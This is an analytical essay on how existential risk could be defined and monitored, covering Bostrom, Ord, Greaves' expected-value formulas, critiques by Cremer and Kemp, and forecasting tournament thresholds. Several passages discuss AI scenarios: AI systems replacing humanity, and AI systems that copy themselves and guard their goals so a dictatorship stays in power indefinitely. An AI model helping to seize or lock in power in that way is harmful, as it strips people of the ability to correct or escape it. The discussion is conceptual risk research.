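# Defining existential risk in measurable terms when its causes are unknown and the world is only partly observed

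## What existential risk is and why it is hard to monitor

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of some other event that permanently destroys most of the value humanity's future could have had. Researchers discuss possible causes such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, extreme climate change and advanced artificial intelligence, as well as natural hazards such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. The academic study of these risks is about two decades old, and much of it concerns how likely such a catastrophe is and how much it would matter. A separate, practical problem is how to tell whether the danger is growing or shrinking.

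Suppose a government sets up an office whose only duty is to report every quarter whether existential risk has risen. Nations have given no international institution a task like this, as the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) noted in *Existential risks to humanity*, an essay for the United Nations' Human Development Report. California has a limited version. SB 53, a state law on AI, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable AI models) to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their own internal use of those models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). From January 2027 the office must also produce a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, as the California Legislature's analysis of *SB 53* explains. The imagined office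 would have a harder task, because it would have to look at the whole world and decide what to count, while California's receives assessments that companies have already made about one technology.

### The definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the term its meaning in *Existential Risks* (2002), which calls a risk existential if the bad outcome would either wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". His *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013) revised this to a risk that such life will die out too early, or that its potential to develop in desirable ways will suffer "permanent and drastic destruction". Ord's definition is shorter: an existential catastrophe is "the destruction of humanity's long-term potential", and an existential risk is a risk of such a catastrophe.

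Ord's two definitions separate the risk from the event. People often confuse the two, as Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* points out. It quotes a paper on pandemics that gives the chance of a pandemic "causing an existential risk", which literally means the chance of a chance. The office reports on the risk, which is a probability and cannot be measured directly. Events will not reveal it either. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at one in six, an estimate that Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp (2024) discuss in *Democratising Risk*. Spread evenly over 400 quarters, that is about 1 in 2,200 per quarter. Even if the risk doubled, the staff would most likely see no catastrophe that quarter, and quite possibly none for the rest of their careers.

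It is also somewhat unclear what "risen" means. For Bostrom, the probability in question is the best current subjective estimate. Before the first atomic test in 1945, there was some concern that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counts it as an existential risk at the time because people then had reason to give it some probability. New knowledge has also changed the estimated risk from asteroids. Ord puts the chance that an asteroid between 1 and 10 kilometres across will hit the Earth at 1 in 6,000 for an average century and 1 in 120,000 for the next one. The second figure is twenty times lower because it excludes the 95 percent of such asteroids that astronomers have already found. The office could therefore report a large fall in risk when only the estimate had changed, and each time it would have to say whether the world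 had changed or only what people knew about it.

Existential catastrophe includes more than extinction. In *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord (2015) imagine a totalitarian regime that takes control of the whole Earth and uses mass surveillance to prevent any rebellion. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano stops agriculture for decades and nobody survives. In their view, the existential catastrophe happened when the regime became impossible to escape, long before the eruption caused extinction. A state of affairs that has become practically impossible to reverse is called lock-in. In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) describes all existential catastrophes as "getting locked into a bad set of futures", whether that means a world without humans, a world without civilisation or a lasting dystopia. Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*,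 also considers and rejects human extinction as a definition, but defining the alternative terms "potential" and "value" takes long argument too.

A global catastrophe is very severe harm on a world scale from which humanity may still recover. By Ord's figures, the Black Death killed between a quarter and a half of the people in Europe, about a tenth of everyone alive. Humanity recovered, so it was not an existential catastrophe.

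These distinctions make population, the most obvious thing to measure, a poor indicator of existential catastrophe. Bostrom observes that the 1918 influenza, the two world wars and the Holocaust barely show up on a graph of world population over the last century. Population figures would also not show when Cotton-Barratt and Ord's regime closed off the last chance of escape, if it took power without much killing. Some existential catastrophes might not look like catastrophes to anyone living through them. In one of Ord's cases, which Convergence Analysis takes up, humanity irrevocably gives up further technological progress. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate a child, where nobody suffers at the time but the loss is enormous.

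### From a definition to a measurement

An operational definition specifies which measurements decide whether a term applies. For example, a person has a fever if a thermometer reads above an agreed figure. Global catastrophe can be defined in the same way. Cremer and Kemp mention the loss of 10 percent of the world's population as the sort of threshold researchers use. The 1918 influenza killed roughly 3 percent, so it doesn't qualify. The Black Death is very close to the threshold, so whether it qualifies depends on how accurately historians can estimate the number of deaths. People may dispute the 10 percent figure, but those who accept it and have the same data will reach the same answer.

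Existential catastrophe has no precise threshold. Cremer and Kemp judge the standard definitions too ambiguous for any rigorous or replicable risk assessment. They ask how severe the destruction must be, how likely it must be that the loss is permanent, and how probable the catastrophe must be before it counts as an existential risk. Ord acknowledges that he leaves these thresholds vague. That does little harm in an argument about moral priorities, but in monitoring it would mean that two analysts could study the same quarter and report opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

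The *state* of the world is everything about it at one moment that affects what happens next, including where the warheads are, which viruses are stored in which freezers, and what a head of government intends to do tomorrow. A *feature* is one measurable aspect of the state, such as the world's population or its grain stocks. People measure features rather than the whole state, often with some error. *Partial observability* is the condition of having measurements of only some features.

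When people can't measure the quantity that matters, they measure something else in its place, called a *proxy*. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, regulators presume that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the elementary steps of a computer's arithmetic. In the position paper *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), IBM researcher Takayuki Osogami accepts that this proxy for capability has worked fairly well for language models of similar design, but explains why it is less reliable for newer systems. Much of their reasoning ability comes from computation they perform after training, while they work on a problem, and a count of training operations doesn't include that computation.

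A *pathway* is a chain of causes that leads from the present to a catastrophe. Ord describes one in which nuclear war sets cities on fire, ash rises into the stratosphere, the Earth cools for years, harvests fail and civilisation perhaps collapses from hunger. Scientists discovered this pathway only in the early 1980s, almost forty years after the first nuclear weapons. An office set up in 1960 to monitor nuclear risk could have counted warheads, but it would have had no particular reason to ask how much smoke a burning city makes or how many months of food the world had in store.

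### Osogami's argument

Osogami wants to know how a regulator could tell whether an AI agent, a system that perceives its surroundings and acts on them, may safely take a given action. Much research on safe AI answers with a mathematical model, the Markov decision process. The world is in some state *s*, the agent takes an action *a*, and the next state *s′* follows with probability *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*). Designers mark certain states, or certain pairs of state and action, as unsafe, and the agent must avoid them. Osogami calls this principled in theory. But someone has to be able to say which state the world is in and which states are the bad ones, and for existential risk he thinks that nobody can do either. His reasoning carries over from the agent to the government office, and in that general form it runs:

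1. Nobody knows what would trigger an existential catastrophe.
2. So nobody can list the features of the world that would reveal one coming.
3. Nobody can observe the whole state of the world either.
4. So monitoring the state of the world cannot protect us.

The conclusion is stronger than anything Osogami writes. Discussing the actions of AI agents, he calls it "impractical" to pick out features to monitor and "equally infeasible" to observe the full state. He therefore proposes limiting how many actions in a row an agent may take on its own, which a regulator could enforce without observing the state at all.

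The field's history gives some support to the claim that nobody knows the trigger. Bostrom's 2002 paper lists ways intelligent life on Earth might end suddenly, in rough order of how probable he then thought they were. Deliberate misuse of nanotechnology comes first, ahead of nuclear war. Badly programmed superintelligence is fourth, just after the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. Cremer and Kemp report that by 2020 Ord considered AI the biggest contributor to existential risk over the next hundred years. An office that had used Bostrom's list to choose which features to monitor would have begun by looking for self-replicating machines the size of bacteria. Bostrom acknowledged that his list might be incomplete by including "something unforeseen". Ord presumes there are undiscovered natural hazards, since people discovered most of the known ones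 only within the last century.

Still, people understand some of the causes. For asteroids, they know the trigger and which features matter (size and orbit), and have tracked most of the objects. This is consistent with Osogami's claim, which is that we cannot "exhaustively identify" the possible causes and so cannot name features that would "reliably indicate" danger. A list that falls short of both standards can still be well worth having. But the office has to say whether existential risk as a whole went up or down. Nuclear arsenals have shrunk greatly since the late 1980s, which in Ord's view has lowered the risk from nuclear war, while advances in biotechnology have made biological weapons easier to build. The office would have to weigh these trends against each other, and then allow for whatever is missing from its list.

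Hardly anyone would dispute that we cannot observe the whole state of the world. Some of it is secret. Ord thinks it would be a serious mistake to believe that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 stopped all bioweapons programmes, and in 2020 the convention had a staff of four. There are other parts that nobody has thought of measuring. But this premise alone proves little, because partial observability prevents monitoring only when nothing we can observe varies with the part that matters. A doctor observes almost nothing of what goes on inside a patient, yet a thermometer is still useful. The case that existential risk is hard to monitor therefore depends mostly on the claim that nobody can list the right features.

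That claim assumes that features must be chosen by cause, so that not knowing the causes means not knowing what to watch. Osogami does not defend this assumption, and the example of the thermometer suggests it is wrong, because many different infections produce a fever and a doctor can detect one without knowing which infection the patient has. An office might track outcomes, such as deaths or the loss of functioning governments, whatever caused them. It might raise an alarm when the world moves unusually far from some baseline, or it might choose features based on what humanity needs to survive.

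Food is the clearest case of such a need. An asteroid strike and a nuclear war have little in common as causes, but according to Ord, both would fill the stratosphere with dust or ash and cool the Earth for years. The supervolcano in Cotton-Barratt and Ord's story also kills by ending agriculture. Grain stocks therefore matter in all three cases. Cremer and Kemp similarly ask risk assessors to study vulnerability (roughly, how easily a society breaks) and exposure (roughly, how much of it is in harm's way) as well as hazards.

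Each of these choices has a drawback. Deaths are a late signal. Large changes happen all the time, and many of them are welcome. Monitoring granaries would not help the office detect a regime that feeds everyone and that nobody can ever overthrow. Whether any such feature is good enough to answer Osogami remains open, and the comparison with the thermometer makes the office's task look easier than it is. Doctors learned what a fever means from many patients, some of whom died. Bostrom insists that nobody can learn about existential catastrophe by trial and error. The office could not test its instruments that way either, because it would have no past case against which to check a reading.

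## Definitions by lost value and lost potential

Even without past cases to learn from, the imagined government office could ask whether an event that has happened or might happen fits the definition of an existential catastrophe. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (working paper 2023; published in the philosophy journal *The Monist* in 2024), Greaves tests the candidate definitions with thought experiments to find which best fits the cases that worry people who study these risks. For the office, what an observer would have to know to apply each definition matters just as much.

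### Premature extinction

The simplest definition is human extinction, which an observer could check with a reliable count of living humans. Greaves finds it too crude. Humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, if only because of the heat death of the universe, so the catastrophe is dying out early. And if humans slowly evolved into another species, *Homo sapiens* would be gone, but nothing terrible would have happened. She thinks the same could be true if other beings, including artificial ones, replaced humans, as long as they were intelligent and sentient (able to have experiences that feel good or bad). She therefore changes the definition to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth.

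The improvement makes the definition much harder to apply. Suppose AI systems replace humans and build a large civilisation of their own. An observer would have to know whether the systems are sentient, and there is no agreed test for that. Greaves adds in a footnote that even a takeover by non-sentient AI need not be a catastrophe if the AI later creates large numbers of other beings whose lives go well. The observer would also need some idea of how long humanity would otherwise have lasted to judge whether its end was "premature".

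Defining existential risk as the risk of extinction also leaves out cases that seem about as bad. After a nuclear war or a pandemic, a few survivors might live at subsistence level while advanced civilisation never returns. Extreme climate change might permanently cut the number of people the Earth can support without hastening extinction. Cotton-Barratt and Ord like the extinction definition for its clarity and advise people to say "extinction risk" when they mean that, but they too want a wider definition that covers cases like these.

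### Value actually lost

Greaves widens the definition of existential catastrophe to include any event about as bad as premature extinction, or worse. In one version, it is an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. That value is the difference between the future we get and the one we would get if humanity died out immediately and painlessly.

This version, which philosophers call *ex post*, depends on what actually happens in the end. To apply it, an observer would need to know the whole future after the event and the future that would have followed without it, and nobody knows either. For example, if a regime backed by AI took over the world tomorrow and looked certain to last, people could not be sure that this was an existential catastrophe. They would naturally call it one, but they would be wrong if the regime fell after ten years.

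The definition could also count trivial acts as existential catastrophes. Such acts affect which people come to exist, so helping someone across the road might lead, a century later, to a permanent world dictatorship. Helping them would then be an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this a little strange but perhaps correct. It gives nobody a reason not to help, because refusing is just as likely to have such an effect. Counting only the harm that belongs to the event itself, as one counts the deaths in the 2004 tsunami, doesn't solve the problem, because nearly all the harm of an existential catastrophe lies in the long future after it. An office that used this definition would have to accept that an ordinary act of kindness last quarter might have been an existential catastrophe.

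### Expected value lost

Cotton-Barratt and Ord propose defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of *expected value*, which is the average value of all possible futures, weighted by probability. They arrived at this definition by considering a totalitarian regime from which humanity has only a slight chance of escaping. Bostrom's definition requires the destruction of humanity's potential to be permanent. Excluding the regime would leave out the kind of event people want to prevent, but if the regime counts and humanity later escapes, the loss was not permanent.

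Greaves writes this more exactly. An event *C* is an existential catastrophe if

*E*[*V*, *p*] − *E*[*V*, *p*(· | *C*)] > α (*E*[*V*, *p*] − *E*[*V*, *p*(· | *X*)])

Here *V* is the value of a possible future, *p* is the set of probabilities that a particular evaluator's evidence supports at a given time, and *E*[*V*, *p*] is the expected value under those probabilities. The expression *p*(· | *C*) is the same set of probabilities revised on the assumption that *C* happens, and *X* is the immediate, painless extinction of humanity. The left side is the amount by which *C* lowers expected value. The bracket on the right is the amount by which extinction would lower it, and α is the fraction of that amount that counts as "large". Greaves says one might set α at 90 percent, but that 50 percent would also be reasonable.

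The inequality includes a comparison with extinction because value may have no natural zero. Everyday temperature scales have the same problem. Half of 20°C is 10°C, but half of the same temperature in Fahrenheit, 68°F, is 34°F, or about 1°C. Half of the difference between two temperatures is the same on both scales, and the inequality uses only differences in value.

In her case *Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch*, a totalitarian regime takes over the world. People have around a 1 percent chance of overthrowing it; otherwise it will last until humanity dies out. Suppose, for illustration, that a free future is worth 100, a future under the regime 1 and extinction 0, and that a free future was certain before the takeover. The takeover then reduces expected value from 100 to 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 1 = 1.99. This is a loss of 98.01 percent, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe whether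 α is 50 or 90 percent.

The choice of α starts to matter when the regime is less secure. With the same values, a takeover passes the 90 percent test only if the chance of escape is below about 9 percent, but it passes the 50 percent test if the chance is below about 49.5 percent. A takeover by a regime with a one-in-five chance of falling would therefore be an existential catastrophe under the 50 percent test but not under the 90 percent test, and Greaves considers both settings reasonable. To apply the definition, an observer needs the probability of escape, the value of each kind of future, and an agreed α. An office could at least try to estimate the probability, but it has no instrument for the other two.

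The inequality also works only if humanity's future is worth having. Greaves acknowledges that some people think it isn't, for instance because they give far more weight to suffering than to happiness, or because of what humans do to other animals. Suppose the expected value of humanity's future is −10 and extinction is worth 0. With α at 90 percent, the right side is −9. An event that changes nothing lowers expected value by 0, which is more than −9, so it satisfies the inequality, as does nearly every other event. Greaves accepts that her definitions pick out very bad events only if early extinction would be very bad. People who think otherwise would need another benchmark, and she leaves open what it should be.

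### Evidence of a catastrophe and its causes

An evaluator can revise probabilities "on the assumption that *C* happens" in two ways, which can give opposite verdicts. In *conditioning*, the usual way, the evaluator rules out every possible world in which *C* doesn't happen and scales up the probabilities of the rest until they add up to one. In *counterfactual imaging*, the evaluator takes each world in which *C* doesn't happen and moves its probability to the world that would have resulted if *C* had happened.

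Conditioning on *C* changes the probability of whatever *C* is evidence for, while imaging on *C* changes only the probability of what *C* would bring about. For example, a drop in a barometer's needle is evidence of a coming storm, so conditioning on a drop raises the probability of a storm. But if the needle had dropped on a day when the air pressure was steady, perhaps because someone pushed it, the weather would have been the same. Imaging on a drop therefore does not change the probability of a storm.

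Greaves applies both definitions to a case she calls *Secret lock-in*. A dictatorship takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance movement forms, and people hope to overthrow the regime within their lifetimes. But powerful AI has made the regime permanent, and only its inner core knows this. Everyone else could rationally keep hoping until the end of humanity. The case raises the question of whether it would be an existential catastrophe if people one day discovered the truth.

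Suppose that before the discovery people thought there was a 20 percent chance that the regime was permanent, and otherwise expected it to fall and a free future to follow. With the same values as before, expected value was 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 1 = 80.2. Conditioning on the discovery makes permanence almost certain, so expected value drops to about 1, a loss of nearly 99 percent, and the discovery counts as an existential catastrophe. Under imaging, expected value stays at 80.2, because finding evidence of permanence doesn't make a regime permanent. Greaves prefers imaging because it seems more natural to say that the catastrophe happened at the takeover and people later found out about it. But she doesn't think counting the discovery as a catastrophe would do much harm, since nobody could sensibly respond by trying to prevent the discovery.

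An office that used conditioning would record a catastrophe whenever it received bad enough news. An office that used imaging could distinguish bad news from bad events, but only if it understood what causes what. Prediction requires less, since a forecaster can predict a storm from a barometer without understanding what causes the storm.

Imaging doesn't solve the problem of the takeover itself. Relative to the public's evidence, a takeover by a dictatorship of unknown strength lowers expected value from 100 to 80.2, a loss of about 20 percent, which is not an existential catastrophe on either setting of α. Relative to what the inner core knows, it lowers expected value from 100 to 1. Both groups would be applying the definition correctly, and Greaves accepts that whether an event counts as an existential catastrophe depends on who is evaluating it. The public could ask instead whether a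 takeover by a *permanent* dictatorship would be an existential catastrophe. It clearly would be, but they still wouldn't know whether one had happened.

One could avoid this by using probabilities that don't depend on anybody's evidence. Cotton-Barratt and Ord had objective probabilities in mind. Greaves considers the sort of chances that appear in large-scale theories of human affairs, as when President Kennedy put the chance of all-out nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis at "somewhere between one out of three and even". In *Secret lock-in*, the chance of recovery in this sense collapses at the takeover, whether or not anyone knows about it. But psychology and the various social sciences describe the world at different levels, and it is unclear which theory should supply the chances. Mainly for this reason, Greaves leans towards probabilities based on evidence. Objective probabilities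 would also be of little help to the people in her story, who cannot learn what the chances are.

The measured loss also depends on when the probabilities are assessed. Suppose a permanent regime took over in 2010 and everyone has known it since. By 2023 everyone's probabilities already include the takeover, so assuming that it happened doesn't lower expected value. Greaves suggests judging an event by the probabilities that held before it, which an office could do by keeping its old estimates. The office would also have to decide how far back to look. If expected value fell by a tenth every quarter, more than half would be gone after seven quarters and more than nine tenths after twenty-two. But an office that compared each quarter only with the one before would never find a 50 percent loss, so it would never report an existential catastrophe.

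### Lost potential

Bostrom and Ord define existential risk in terms of "potential" rather than expected value. Ord deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential, as Convergence Analysis notes. Greaves considers several ways to make the term precise.

One is to equate potential with the value of the best future that is still possible. The escape-hatch case shows how far this can differ from expected value:

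| Moment | Expected value | Best future still possible |
|---|---|---|
| Before the takeover | 100 | 100 |
| After the takeover, with a 1% chance of escape | 1.99 | 100 |
| The chance of escape disappears | 1 | 1 |
| Humanity escapes instead | 100 | 100 |

By this measure, the takeover itself causes no loss, and the entire loss occurs when the last chance of escape disappears. Greaves thinks this is wrong, since a 1 percent chance of rescue hardly makes the takeover acceptable. She also doubts that the last chance ever disappears completely. Physics allows a tiny probability that a random quantum fluctuation would restore humanity exactly as it was, even after extinction. If every such possibility counts, humanity's potential never falls. Counting only realistic possibilities would bring probabilities back in, because "realistic" means "probable enough".

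Another reading, which Ord considers, equates potential with the expected value of the future if humanity follows the best possible course of action. Greaves rejects it because many of the scenarios that worry people are catastrophes because humanity wouldn't act for the best. For example, if perfect cooperation would bring down a dictatorship, the dictatorship wouldn't reduce potential in this sense, even if everyone knew that such cooperation wouldn't happen.

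She concludes that potential is best understood as expected value. If so, the shorter definitions are no easier to apply, because Ord's "destruction of humanity's long-term potential" requires the same probabilities, values and cut-off as the inequality.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that if humanity falls under such a regime and later loses its hope of escape, it suffers two existential catastrophes, because it loses most of its expected value at the takeover and then most of what remained. With the values in the table, the second loss takes expected value from 1.99 to 1. That is a drop of 49.7 percent, slightly too small to count as a catastrophe even at the lower setting of α. If life under the regime were worth 0.1 instead of 1, the drop would be from about 1.1 to 0.1, or 91 percent, and there would be two catastrophes. The number of catastrophes therefore depends on how a future under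 the regime compares with no future at all.

The last row of the table shows what they call an existential *eucatastrophe*, using J. R. R. Tolkien's word for a sudden turn for the better. It is an event after which there is much more expected value than before, and the origin of life on Earth was probably one. Greaves points out that failing to get a eucatastrophe can look like a catastrophe. Suppose humanity has an even chance of settling space, and that its future is worth 100 if it does and 20 if it doesn't. Expected value is 60. If settlement becomes impossible, expected value falls to 20, a loss of two thirds. She notes that one might decline to call this a catastrophe because never settling space isn't an event. An office that records events could easily miss it for the same reason.

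### Permanence

Greaves ends up preferring the definition based on expected value, with the added condition that the loss must be permanent. She supports this with another thought experiment, *Short-lived astronomical suffering*. In this century a powerful sadist creates a vast number of people whose lives are nothing but torture. They have no descendants, the sadist dies, and after 2200 life goes back to normal. If there are enough victims, expected value falls as much as it would in extinction. She admits that the case is unrealistic and wants to set it aside, because in the cases that worry people, things go badly across the whole future.

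Even here, "permanent" can mean two things. If we add up all the value from the 2020s onwards, the sadist's damage lowers the total for ever. To exclude the case, we have to check, for each later date, whether a large part of the value from that date on is missing. This excludes it because no value is missing from 2201 onwards.

Permanence in that sense is a claim about every later date, so nobody at the time can confirm it. A regime that will last for ever may look exactly like one that will fall in 300 years. A regime with a one-in-a-thousand chance of falling each year will almost certainly fall within 5,000 years, yet it has a 95 percent chance of surviving its first fifty. Fifty years without a successful revolt are therefore nearly as likely under this regime as under a permanent one, and an observer learns very little from them about which kind it is. There is much less doubt that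 extinction is permanent, but it would leave nobody to observe it.

In practice, writers use weaker definitions. Ord, as quoted by Convergence Analysis, includes cases in which "there remains some remote chance of recovery". *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the long-term effects of AI, uses "lock-in" for a state that civilisation "is extremely unlikely to ever leave". An observer can in principle judge at the time whether civilisation is in such a state, because this requires estimating the chance of leaving it rather than knowing the entire future.

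The estimate has to come from understanding how a regime keeps power, since counting the years it has survived is of little use. Forethought describes how a regime might make itself permanent by using AI systems to enforce its constitution. These systems could copy themselves exactly, store the copies in many places, and check their goals against the originals. Someone who knew that a regime had such systems would have good reason, on its first day, to expect it to last. In *Secret lock-in*, the inner core keeps this kind of fact to itself.

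Permanence can also depend on things that haven't happened yet. Forethought imagines a dictator whose hold on power is at first secure for only ten years. He uses those years to secure another twenty, during which AI becomes good enough to keep him in power indefinitely. An observer in the first year would be right to say that nothing irreversible had happened. With climate change, by contrast, the irreversible step comes long before the harm. Convergence Analysis explains that Ord therefore dates such a catastrophe to the point of no return. People might pass that point decades before anyone could be sure they had.

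### Whose values count

All of these definitions except extinction require someone to judge what a future is worth. A commenter on the online version of Cotton-Barratt and Ord's paper objected that whether people face a threat of extinction doesn't depend on anyone's state of mind, but expected value is "all in the eye of the beholder".

Cremer and Kemp extend this into a criticism of the field's standard definitions. They argue that "value" and "potential" seem neutral only because writers leave them undefined, and that the same writers then assume one particular vision, in which technologically enhanced descendants of humanity spread through space. They point out that, under Bostrom's fuller account, humanity would suffer an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably and fairly for a billion years without major technological progress, just as it would if it died in a nuclear war next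 year. Ord counts a permanent return to life without agriculture as a collapse. Cremer and Kemp ask why someone who cares most about virtue, freedom or equality should agree. They also cite a survey in which fewer than a quarter of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of views that includes the ethical theory behind this vision.

They also object to the order of Ord's plan, in which humanity first makes itself safe and then holds a "Long Reflection", a patient collective discussion of what its potential is. People can't tell whether they have made their potential safe until they know what it is, and the steps towards safety already involve choices between values. For example, Bostrom has argued that very dangerous technologies may call for surveillance and policing everywhere. One analyst would report that such a system lowers existential risk, while another would report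 that it raises the risk because an authoritarian state might take it over.

One reply is that people agree about more than this suggests. Cotton-Barratt and Ord say that the various definitions usually give the same verdict. Cremer and Kemp themselves grant that almost nobody wants to live through a nuclear winter, and that most people would agree on avoiding extinction. The agreement may go further, since Greaves observes that even people who don't think extinction would be very bad are likely to see a permanent totalitarian takeover as a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp suggest building on such agreement by first listing dystopias that most theories of value would reject, and only then trying to define humanity's potential.

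Leaving "value" unspecified can also be defended. Cotton-Barratt and Ord use the word to mean whatever we care about, so people with different values can share one definition and fill it in differently. That works for academic discussion. Cremer and Kemp reply that unstated values are harder to challenge than values written into the definition, and I think they are clearly right when the definition is used for monitoring.

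An office would have to choose actual numbers, and whoever chose them would largely determine what it reported. Someone who thought that order and enough food made life under the dictatorship worth 60 instead of 1 would find that the takeover lowers expected value from 100 to 60.4. That loss of about 40 percent would not count as an existential catastrophe even with α at 50 percent.

In a footnote, Greaves would let the concept remain a matter of values and use it to choose which events deserve study, such as lock-in through AI. Researchers could then analyse those events in less value-laden terms. This is close to what Cremer and Kemp want, which is to separate the ethics of extinction and of different kinds of society from the scientific study of what causes catastrophes. They disagree mainly over who should choose the events, and Cremer and Kemp want a democratic process to have a large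 part in the choice.

A definition could also leave out values altogether. Greaves says that the two researchers who proposed the 2015 definition suggested to her that this might have advantages, but she isn't persuaded. One possible advantage is that some scientific settings discourage talk of values. Another concerns people whose values conflict. With a descriptive definition, they can agree on which events count but disagree about how bad those events are, whereas with an evaluative one they agree that the events are terrible but disagree about which ones count. She sees no clear advantage either way. The only purely descriptive definition proposed is extinction, which she considers too narrow. She accepts that adding descriptive conditions can focus attention on the most important cases, though whoever adds them relies on their own beliefs about which cases those are.

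An office has more reason than a philosopher to prefer a descriptive definition, because it could then report that the event had happened and let others argue about how bad it was. Definitions that set numerical thresholds for deaths or lost population are of this kind.

### How much loss is enough

Recent work hasn't settled on one definition. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, covers only extinction-related scenarios, so it uses "existential risk" and "extinction risk" interchangeably. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) adopts Ord's definition unchanged. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) distinguishes extinction from a permanent loss of humans' ability to shape their future, and notes that quantifying existential loss requires explicit choices about values. Probabilities from these works can't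 simply be compared, because they may refer to different events.

Forethought questions whether there should be a cut-off at all. Its example is a world in which terrorists could use advanced bioweapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1 percent to zero, but would also lock in more authoritarian rule and make the future 5 percent less valuable at every later time. Forethought splits the effect of such a choice into two parts:

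change in expected value = (*P*₁ − *P*₀) × *K*₀ + *P*₁ × (*K*₁ − *K*₀)

*P* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. The subscript 0 marks the world without the new government, and 1 marks the world with it. If *K*₀ is 100, the gain in safety adds 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the loss of quality subtracts 5, so expected value falls from 99 to 95. A 5 percent loss is far below any α that Greaves suggests, so an office reporting on existential risk alone would record the new government as an improvement.

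Forethought quotes Bostrom as saying that the concept of existential risk is most useful if likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if they vary continuously. Forethought expects a good deal of variation, partly because groups with different values may divide up the resources of space, so the future could achieve almost any share of its potential value. One reply to *Against Maxipok*, the shorter forum version of the paper, suggests that most lock-ins that prevent the best outcomes would lose more than 90 percent of that value, and so would themselves be existential catastrophes. If so, an office could set α at 50 or 90 percent and seldom notice the difference. But if Forethought is right, many lasting losses would fall between the two settings or below both, and the office's reports would depend heavily on a number that nobody can measure.

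## Definitions by numerical threshold

Institutions can count deaths, survivors and money even if they cannot measure the value of the future. Turning such a count into a definition requires a threshold. Forecasters have had to set thresholds so that their predictions can be scored, and lawmakers have had to set them so that companies know when a legal duty applies.

### Deaths and survivors

The Forecasting Research Institute studies how people predict events that matter to public policy. In 2022 it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people estimated the chances of various disasters and tried to persuade one another. The participants included experts on particular risks and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier forecasting contests, mostly on political questions that had an answer within two years.

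The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10 percent of all humans within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. With 8 billion people alive, the first threshold requires more than 800 million deaths, and the second requires fewer than one survivor for every 1.6 million people. The first threshold marks a global catastrophe rather than an existential one, because humanity could recover from losing a tenth of its people. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, nevertheless called both events types of existential catastrophe in the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*.

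The median superforecaster gave AI a 2.13 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38 percent chance of causing extinction. The median AI expert gave 12 percent and 3 percent. The extinction estimate was therefore about a sixth of the catastrophe estimate for superforecasters and a quarter for experts, even though extinction requires ten times as many deaths. Many participants evidently thought an AI able to kill a tenth of humanity might well go on to kill nearly everyone.

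These forecasts date from the autumn of 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the two groups did about equally well overall on the 38 shorter-term tournament questions settled by mid-2025, so later events have not shown which group to believe.

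The Forecasting Research Institute asked about the 10 percent threshold again in May and June 2026, with a different panel. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives separate results for two scenarios. If AI is still only a capable assistant to human workers in 2030, the median expert sees a 2 percent chance that AI causes a catastrophe by 2100. If by 2030 it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks, the median estimates are 10 percent for a catastrophe caused by AI and 15 percent for one from any cause. The 10 percent figure does not show a fall from the 12 percent given in 2022, because the experts are different people and the newer figures each assume a particular scenario.

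The five-year limit matters as much as the percentage. Without it, the Black Death would come very close to the threshold on Ord's figures. *The Extinction Tournament*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post about the results, gives a toll of about 20 percent of humanity each for the Black Death and the Mongol conquests. But both lasted a few decades, so it is unclear whether anything in recorded history would count as a catastrophe under the tournament's definition. An office that applied the definition to the past would have no clear cases to learn from.

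### Unrecoverable collapse

The tournament's thresholds for catastrophe and extinction are far apart, so events with very different long-term outcomes fall into the same category. A war that kills 60 percent of humanity and leaves survivors who never rebuild civilisation counts as a catastrophe but not as extinction, and so does a pandemic from which the world recovers in ten years.

In a follow-up project in April and May 2023, the institute tried to define existential catastrophe itself. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, count human extinction and also "unrecoverable collapse", which can happen in two ways:

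- World GDP, the value of everything people produce in a year, stays under $1 trillion in 2022 dollars for at least a million years without a break.
- The human population stays below 1 million for at least as long.

In both cases the million years must begin before 2100. The researchers first wanted a definition closer to Ord's, but could not find satisfactory criteria for deciding whether a dystopia was unrecoverable or humanity's potential had been destroyed.

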